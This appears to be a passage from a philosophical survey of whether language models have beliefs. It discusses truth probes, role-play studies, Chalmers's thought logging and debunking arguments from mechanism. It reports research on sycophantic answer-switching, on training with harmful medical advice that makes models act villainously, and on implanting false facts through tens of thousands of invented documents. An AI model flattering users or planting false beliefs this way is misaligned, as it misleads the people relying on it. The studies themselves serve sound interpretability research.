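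The same probes failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. They compared each lie with a case that had the same question and biography but a different suggested answer, and in which the model kept its original answer. The probes barely distinguished the two, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

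The word "lie" may be wrong for some of these cases. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics tells Ann that the answer is A, she may change her mind. If the model did the same, it wouldn't be contradicting anything it still believed, and a truth probe would have no lie to detect. Ying and colleagues have some evidence against this, because a probe they trained on all their sets together performed well on each, including the sycophantic answers. Something in the activations therefore distinguishes the switched answers, but it could be a record that the model went along with the user rather than disbelief.

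The probes also failed on a set whose instructions told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted the model's *true* statements there as lies, because they went against what the user expected. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against using the probes to detect lies than against using them to detect truth.

The probe trained on all these sets found a single direction that can separate true from false across them, so that direction meets the requirements of accuracy and uniformity. To test for use, the researchers pushed the model's activations along different directions while it answered questions. Pushing along a direction specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. Ying and colleagues conclude that the general direction,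 though it tracks truth, may play no part in making the model's answers true. If so, the best candidates for beliefs are several narrower states.

The experiments by Poulis and colleagues are also evidence against a single truth signal. Their city probe could judge a sentence claiming both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany, but it did much worse on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which the model can compare without counting, scored only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was there in another form. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence about a city also rotated the truth direction until it was almost at right angles to the original.

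Probes did poorly on harder problems, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, but the reason is unclear. The probes may have missed the model's belief, or a small model may have had no belief about whether the equation was correct when it reached the full stop. The study didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Playing Darwin

Researchers can also apply truth probes to the flat-earther and the Ptolemaic astronomer, whom von Klinski and colleagues counted as liars. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical roles, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each role they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin,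 and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

They then used a probe to read the model's truth signal, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also tested how firmly the model stood by the character's errors. In one test, they put a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

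A prompt alone made the model identify itself as the character every time. Training it on 300 answers in the character's voice made it play the part more fully, but raised the truth signal for the character's errors by only 0.05. The model defended these errors 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often retracted an error while staying in character.

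Two other kinds of training had larger effects. One, Open Character Training, starts from a written account of the character's outlook and also trains the model on the character's reflections about itself. The other trains the model on harmful medical advice, which, like training on insecure code, can make it act like a villain in unrelated conversations.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth signal | Defends false claims | Reasons from them |
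|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different claims from the other two. Its truth signal rose on statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, so 0.28 and 0.05 aren't quite comparable. Even so, how often a model acts a part is evidently a poor guide to how far its truth signal has moved. The villainous model gave clearly harmful answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, whereas the model playing Darwin almost always said it was Darwin. The deeper character training and the medical advice also made models defend falsehoods about equally often, although the signal moved more than twice as far in one as in the other.

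The signal partly matched the behaviour on individual statements. The lightly trained model defended about 7% of statements whose truth score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues describe this relationship as weak but unambiguous.

They also warn that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and their figures give some support to this. The characters' errors scored 0.43 on average after the light training, which had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at almost 0.4. If the model simply represented them as false, they should have scored near 0. Perhaps the aether scores higher than an arbitrary falsehood because so many people once wrote about it as real.

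If the probe does measure belief, these results favour the comparison with an actor. A model that has only read a prompt or a few hundred sample answers says what Darwin would say, while its internal verdict hardly changes. But this is evidence about what the network represents, so someone who thinks the persona is the believer could reply that the probe measured the wrong thing, just as scanning an actor would not show what Hamlet believes.

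### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also try to give a model false beliefs of its own, rather than asking it to play someone who has them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 24 false facts, one at a time, again in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F.

The researchers compared three methods. They told the model the false fact in a prompt designed to be as convincing as possible, edited the parameters that seemed to store the original fact, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the false fact were true. These documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and the researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

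They measured how deeply the model believed the fact in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? They asked the model to write the software for a smart oven, and to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.
- Robustness: does the model keep to the fact under pressure? They told it that some of its training had been false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against it for four turns.
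- Internal representations: do the model's activations treat the fact as they treat ordinary truths?

Training on documents worked best, while editing the parameters seldom produced a belief that the model could apply elsewhere. After training on documents, the model used most of the facts in indirect tasks, defended them in debate and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent to accept them. Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with a model that reasons before answering and found that longer reasoning made little difference. In one case the model mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but still answered 450°F.

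Training implanted false claims more firmly when they were plausible. It worked well for invented news, such as a report that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to a rival league, and mostly worked for technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The results were brittle for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel would call this model a borderline believer.

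For the facts implanted by documents, the results of an ordinary truth probe mostly matched the model's behaviour. The probe classified the false facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the most outrageous ones. But it gave similar results for facts the model had only read in a prompt, which the model often gave up when challenged. So for prompted facts, the probe and the robustness test gave conflicting evidence about belief.

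This also contrasts with the role-play study, where prompts hardly affected the truth signal. Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to speak as someone else, whereas Slocum and colleagues gave it a detailed case for the false fact. A probe that measures what is true *according to the text so far* would respond much more strongly to the detailed case.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 and tested it on the one left out. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It misclassified only some of the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated earlier.

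The researchers rightly don't conclude that the model secretly disbelieved the facts that the probe detected, because false facts may leave distinctive traces for other reasons. They found that the probe relied partly on patterns connected with how statistically typical a text is. The invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do. A person might likewise remember that a fact came from an astonishing article and still believe it.

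### A log of what a model thinks

Researchers use truth probes to test whether a model has something like a belief about a sentence they supply. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the much more ambitious goal of interpreting models in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The proposition is what is believed, wanted or supposed, and the same proposition can be the object of different attitudes. For example, Ann can believe that it will rain, hope that it will, or merely suppose that it will while planning a picnic.

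Much research on models' internal states finds concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers argues that finding concepts isn't enough to show what a model believes. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding propositions isn't enough either, because a model that represents an earthquake happening may believe that one has happened or may be trying to cause one.

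Chalmers's central challenge is thought logging, or building a system that records a model's most relevant attitudes as they change. When Claude 3.5 Haiku considered the case of a pregnant patient, an ideal log might have recorded that Claude believed she had high blood pressure, thought pre-eclampsia was the most likely diagnosis, and aimed to name a symptom that would confirm it. Nobody can yet produce a complete log, though Chalmers expects partial progress.

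A truth probe would supply only a small part of an account of a model's attitudes. The researcher chooses the sentence, so the probe doesn't reveal which propositions the model was considering before anyone asked. A high score also doesn't establish which attitude the model has towards the proposition. A model that has read a persuasive prompt about cakes might only be supposing that they bake at 450°F, which would explain why it drops the idea so easily. The stricter probe that Slocum and colleagues trained had also picked up patterns connected with hypothetical scenarios. To separate belief from supposition, researchers would need to find out how the model uses a proposition as well as whether it marks it as true, and they would need other methods to identify goals.

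Most human beliefs are also inactive most of the time. Ann believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep. Chalmers calls such a belief dispositional, and contrasts it with an occurrent attitude, which is active at a particular moment. He suggests that a network's activations encode occurrent attitudes and its parameters encode dispositional ones. Probes read activations, so on this view they detect an occurrent attitude, the model's judgment of a sentence it has just processed.

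Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes, which may include maps as well as sentences and needn't belong to a mind, so he doesn't insist that models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. By this standard, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it should be 70. Researchers can therefore begin without deciding whether models have minds, but a successful log wouldn't establish whether they have them.

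The proposal revives what Davidson called radical interpretation, the task of working out what someone believes and means from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. In 1974 Lewis allowed all the physical facts about an imagined man called Karl, and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Researchers can record every activation in a language model, so they have nearly as much information about it as Lewis imagined having about Karl.

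They would still need principles for turning those facts into attitudes, and Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements are a start for belief. The principles may not lead to one answer. If Quine and Davidson were right that rival interpretations can fit all the evidence, two teams could compile different logs from the same activations, and nothing in the network would make one log the correct one. Engineers might not mind if both logs predicted the same behaviour. A representationalist would have to say either that the teams had missed something in the network or that the network had no definite beliefs.

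## Does a mechanistic explanation show that a model has no beliefs or understanding?

Some people see no need to look for beliefs among a model's activations, because engineers already know what kind of thing the model does with them. Their argument goes like this:

1. Arithmetic that predicts tokens fully explains a language model's outputs.
2. Nothing needs beliefs or understanding to produce outputs that have such an explanation.
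3. So language models have no beliefs and understand nothing.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it explains the evidence for something (here, sensible conversation) without assuming that the thing exists. On its own, that explanation doesn't establish the conclusion, because a model could have beliefs or understanding even if we can explain its conversation without them. The argument also needs the rule that we shouldn't attribute a state to something if we can explain everything it does without mentioning that state.

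### Burundi and the pot of water

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a chatbot called BOT. Both say Burundi. Shanahan argued that BOT's network really answers a different question, which is what words are likely to come next given the statistics of public text. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything that could be known.

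He concluded that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, "because all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". A bare model here is the network alone, without the program that feeds it a conversation and collects its replies. He thought it at least made sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but he still answered no for a simple chatbot, because it can't check what it says against the world.

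Shanahan considered the objection that training might produce mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He replied that no mechanism in a bare model can in itself be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. The truth probes trained on Llama models suggest that this is too strong, since some of the models' internal states vary with truth across a wide range of sentences. But this finding doesn't rebut his main point, that a believer must be able to use evidence from the world to correct its false beliefs.

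Many readers took Shanahan to mean that a system that predicts tokens can't have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects that reading and regrets some of his wording. He says his claims are about how people should use words. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally in situations such as someone going over to a pot, looking in, and reporting whether it is full of water. A simple chatbot can't do this, so we need to be careful about saying it believes things. We need less caution as systems become able to process pictures, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot.

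All these systems, including the robot, depend on a network that does the same kind of arithmetic. So on Shanahan's view, the arithmetic can't rule out belief.

### The man on the ladder

Philosophers argued about whether mechanisms exclude minds long before language models existed. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a complete theory of the nervous system, with laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m". The theory would explain every bodily movement not caused by outside forces, without any reference to purposes.

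Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it. If his neural states are sufficient for all his movements, Malcolm argued, he would have moved the same way even if he hadn't wanted his hat. It would then be false that he climbed because he wanted it.

Malcolm thought the principle that connects wanting with acting was true because of what "wants" means. For example, if a man wants his hat, believes he must climb a ladder to get it, and nothing interferes, he will climb. Malcolm therefore didn't think the theory could disprove the principle. It could show only that the principle never applies to anyone, because nobody has wants, intentions or beliefs. The debunkers conclude the same about language models.

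It has the odd consequence that anyone who asserted that the theory was true would provide a counterexample to it, because asserting something is an intentional act. Malcolm didn't infer that the theory must be false. In a postscript, he admitted that he hadn't proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other, and he hoped someone would convincingly defend their compatibility.

One of Malcolm's own examples shows where the argument goes wrong. A man turns a doorknob and the door opens, but turning the knob had no effect. A hidden electric device opened the door, so the man didn't. Malcolm thought a complete neural explanation would raise a similar doubt about whether the man even moved his hand. But an ordinary latch is a mechanism too, and people still open doors that have latches. The electric device matters because it works independently of what the man does, and nothing in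 a complete neural explanation implies that his neurons work independently of what he wants.

Alvin Goldman's reply of 1969, "The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose", concerns this step. Goldman accepted that a want causes a movement only if the movement wouldn't have happened without it. He denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the want unnecessary. Suppose that, by a law of nature, the man wants his hat (W) exactly when he is in neural state N, and that N makes him climb (C):

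W ↔ N, N → C

If he hadn't wanted his hat, he wouldn't have been in N. Unless something else had moved him, he wouldn't have climbed.

Malcolm considered the simplest reason why W and N might go together, that they are the same state, but objected that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain. Lewis's account of mental terms gives investigators a way to look, which is to find the neural state that plays the causal role of wanting the hat. It also explains how the principle about wanting can be true by definition while the neural law is a discovery. In the same way, poisons harm people by definition, while it is a fact of chemistry that arsenic harms people, and the two claims don't compete because arsenic is a poison.

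Dennett's reply, in "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973), relies less on identifying mental states with neural ones. A chess computer's circuits determine every move, but its opponent does best by asking which move would be sensible for the computer. We can explain the same move by its purpose or by the electronics, depending on what we want to know.

Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, defends Malcolm's side with a case adapted from Dennett. A man in a restaurant raises his arm, and we suppose he is signalling to the waiter. Then a neurophysiologist tells us that a freak epileptic discharge caused the movement, and we withdraw our explanation. Williamson doubts that we would respond differently if the neurophysiologist instead gave us twenty volumes about neural pathways.

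The details of the mechanism could matter a great deal. The discharge would have raised the man's arm even in an empty room. The twenty volumes might show that his arm goes up only when he is thirsty and can see a waiter, and comes down when the waiter nods. That would support the original explanation.

### Two causes for one movement

Williamson also objects that the replies of Dennett and Goldman leave mental states with no effects of their own. Jaegwon Kim turned a similar worry into what philosophers call the exclusion problem, and this is the strongest surviving form of Malcolm's argument. It starts from three claims that are hard to accept together:

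- Ann's neural state is sufficient to make her pick up her umbrella.
- Her intention also makes her pick it up, and it isn't the same thing as the neural state.
- Her actions don't all have two sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets hit the victim at once.

Kim developed the problem in 1989 partly as an answer to Goldman, and the blog post *quote of day* (2011) quotes a passage from his argument. If the intention and the neural state are separate sufficient causes, everything Ann does has more causes than it needs. If a law connects the two, the case is less like that of the two bullets, but it is also less plausible that we have two independent explanations.

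Few philosophers are willing to conclude that intentions do nothing. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues suggest in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that many would sooner accept that an action has more causes than it needs. They quote Fodor, who wrote that if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching for it, then "it's the end of the world".

The answer that requires the fewest concessions is that the intention and the neural state are the same thing. In a calculator, a voltage raises the next column's total by one, and so does the carry. These are not rival causes, because in that calculator the voltage is the carry. Philosophers disagree about whether it still makes sense to ask if Ann's neural state moves her arm because it is an intention or only because of its physical properties.

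However philosophers settle the exclusion problem, it arises for anything whose physical parts have sufficient physical causes, so it can't show that language models lack something that people have.

### What "predicts the next token" leaves open

"Predicts the next token" describes the task that developers set a model in training. There are many ways to do that task, so the description alone doesn't show that a model's processing, unlike the activity of neurons, is too simple to involve belief.

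The simplest way to predict the next token is to count. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a program that continues "The best pet is a" by checking how often "dog" and "cat" have followed those words. If it found "dog" 60 times, "cat" 40 times and nothing else, it would give "dog" a probability of 0.6. Such counts don't help with a sum that nobody has written down, but a network that carries digits could still get it right, and that network predicts tokens too. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) makes the general point that each set of parameter values is a particular algorithm for computing the probabilities.

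"Next-token predictor" is also only one of several true descriptions of a language model. It is equally accurate to say that a model only crunches numbers. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that if training gives us a reason to describe a model in terms of tokens as well as numbers, similar reasons may take us further. For instance, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" requires a model to predict a token, but it is also a reasoning task.

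In 2022, Shanahan thought we could fully trust a bare model's arguments only if someone examined its internals and found a mechanism that followed the logic. There would be no need to look for one if knowing that the model predicts tokens were enough to know how it works.

### Do the explanations compete?

Grzankowski and colleagues divide debunking arguments into four kinds, according to the facts they appeal to and what they try to show.

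| Appeals to | The mental state isn't needed | The mental state can't be there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model describes feelings because it trained on people's descriptions of theirs. | A model can't understand language, because it never learned by sharing thoughts with a listener. |
| Mechanism | A model's statements are successful token predictions, so we needn't suppose it has beliefs. | A model can't feel pain, because pain requires a body and its computations have none. |

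Anyone who argues that beliefs aren't needed to explain a model's behaviour, because arithmetic explains it, must show that the two explanations compete and that the arithmetical one is better.

It is hard to show that explaining behaviour by mechanisms competes with explaining it by beliefs. Physiologists might one day explain Ann's every movement by her neurons, and most people still wouldn't conclude that she never believed it would rain. Anyone who argues that a mechanistic explanation shows a model has no beliefs must either accept that conclusion about Ann or say why the two kinds of explanation are compatible in people but not in models. Pointing out that a model only does arithmetic isn't enough, because one could equally point out that a brain is only neurons.

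Even if a mechanistic explanation did compete with one that mentions beliefs, it would rule out beliefs only if it were the better explanation. It assumes less, but that settles the matter only when two explanations are otherwise equally good. In a test that psychologists give to young children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model passes because it keeps track of what people believe, it should also pass tests with quite different stories. "It predicts tokens" is equally consistent with passing and failing them. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to explaining human behaviour as matter in motion, which accounts for any behaviour afterwards but predicts none of it.

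That overstates the point, because anyone with the parameters can predict a model's output probabilities exactly by doing the arithmetic. But doing the arithmetic is the same as running the model, and it gives the result of one test at a time. We can use the hypothesis about tracking beliefs to predict the results of tests that nobody has run, though those predictions may be wrong.

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that debunking may work for reports of conscious experience. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of toothache will probably describe toothache well whether or not it feels anything, so its training plausibly competes with experience as an explanation of what it reports. This argument is harder to apply to belief. If GPT-5.6 Terra's reports, bets and decisions all fit the belief that a patient is ill, an interpretationist will say that this is enough for it to have the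 belief.

### The doctor's question

Queloz and Beckmann object to the debunkers on different grounds. Their "reintroduction argument" is that people who use language models need the concept of understanding, even if they give up the word.

Suppose a language model suggests an unusual diagnosis and a doctor has to decide whether to trust it. The mathematical description of the model won't help, because it applies equally to good and bad diagnoses. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark isn't enough, since the model may have achieved it using shortcuts that fail on this patient. The doctor could check how the model did on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on what is causing the patient's illness, which is what she is trying to find out.

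So the doctor has to ask how the model reached its answer. She needs to know whether the answer would change if the facts that matter to the disease changed, whether it would stay the same if the case were reworded, and whether it fits with what the model says about the disease's course and treatment. Queloz and Beckmann point out that philosophers have used the same features to explain what understanding is. If a debunker replies that the doctor is only looking for "structure-tracking pattern-matching", they answer that this brings back the distinction between understanding and parroting under another name.

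The debunker has a good answer, which is that a distinction can tell us what to trust without telling us what understands. A doctor asks similar questions about a blood test, such as whether it responds to the hormone or to a contaminant, and whether it still works on a sample kept in the fridge overnight. If the test passes, she has good reason to trust it, even though it doesn't understand anything.

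Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a blood test tracks one thing, whereas a good diagnostic model tracks how many causes and symptoms depend on one another. That is much closer to what we expect of a doctor who understands the disease. This makes the new distinction more like the old one, but a debunker may still hold that understanding requires something else, such as conscious experience or contact with the world. He would then concede that "it only predicts tokens" is too crude for the doctor's purposes, but not that the model understands. Queloz and Beckmann list Shanahan among those they are answering, but he could accept most of their argument. He suggested in 2022 that we might eventually need new words for these systems.

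### Mechanisms that a concept excludes

The claim that any complete mechanism excludes belief fails, because it would exclude human beliefs too. A more modest argument can succeed:

1. Nothing understands a subject if it produces its answers about that subject in way K.
2. This model produces its answers about the subject in way K.
3. So this model doesn't understand the subject.

A mechanism shows that a model doesn't understand something only if the way people use the word "understanding" excludes that mechanism and experiments show that the model uses it. The standard example of an excluded mechanism is Block's lookup-table machine, though nobody could build it. A real example is GPT-2's method of sorting film reviews by the actors' names, which most people would agree isn't a way of understanding the reviews. The conclusion applies only to the answers that the mechanism produces, because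 models often contain several mechanisms for one task.

Many arguments of this form have a weak premise. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because models are trained throughout to predict tokens, any beliefs they have must be about statistical relations between tokens. But a system trained towards one goal can learn about other things. A pupil who works only for marks may still learn some history. Similarly, the pre-eclampsia feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to relate more to the disease than to any particular word.

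Other arguments depend on a disputed claim about what a mental state requires. The argument about pain in the table assumes that only something with a body can feel pain, and scientists disagree about that. The argument about sharing thoughts with a listener, which Grzankowski and colleagues attribute to Emily Bender and her co-authors, instead assumes that models don't learn to represent what speakers have in mind. Models might learn to do this because it helps them predict what people will write, or when developers train them on people's ratings of their replies. Someone would have to look inside the models to find out.

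Refuting all these arguments wouldn't show that any model believes or understands anything. Grzankowski and colleagues defend only the cautious view that we may attribute beliefs to a model if it meets the conditions of a plausible, undemanding account of belief, such as Fodor's. They would call such a state "F-belief" if necessary, and they allow that Fodor's account may leave out much of what human belief involves. Whether a given model meets even those conditions is a separate question.

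"It's only arithmetic" is a bad argument against a language model's having beliefs, but refuting it doesn't show that the model has them. "It's only voltages" is an equally bad argument against a pocket calculator's having beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that the calculator believes that 47 and 38 make 85.
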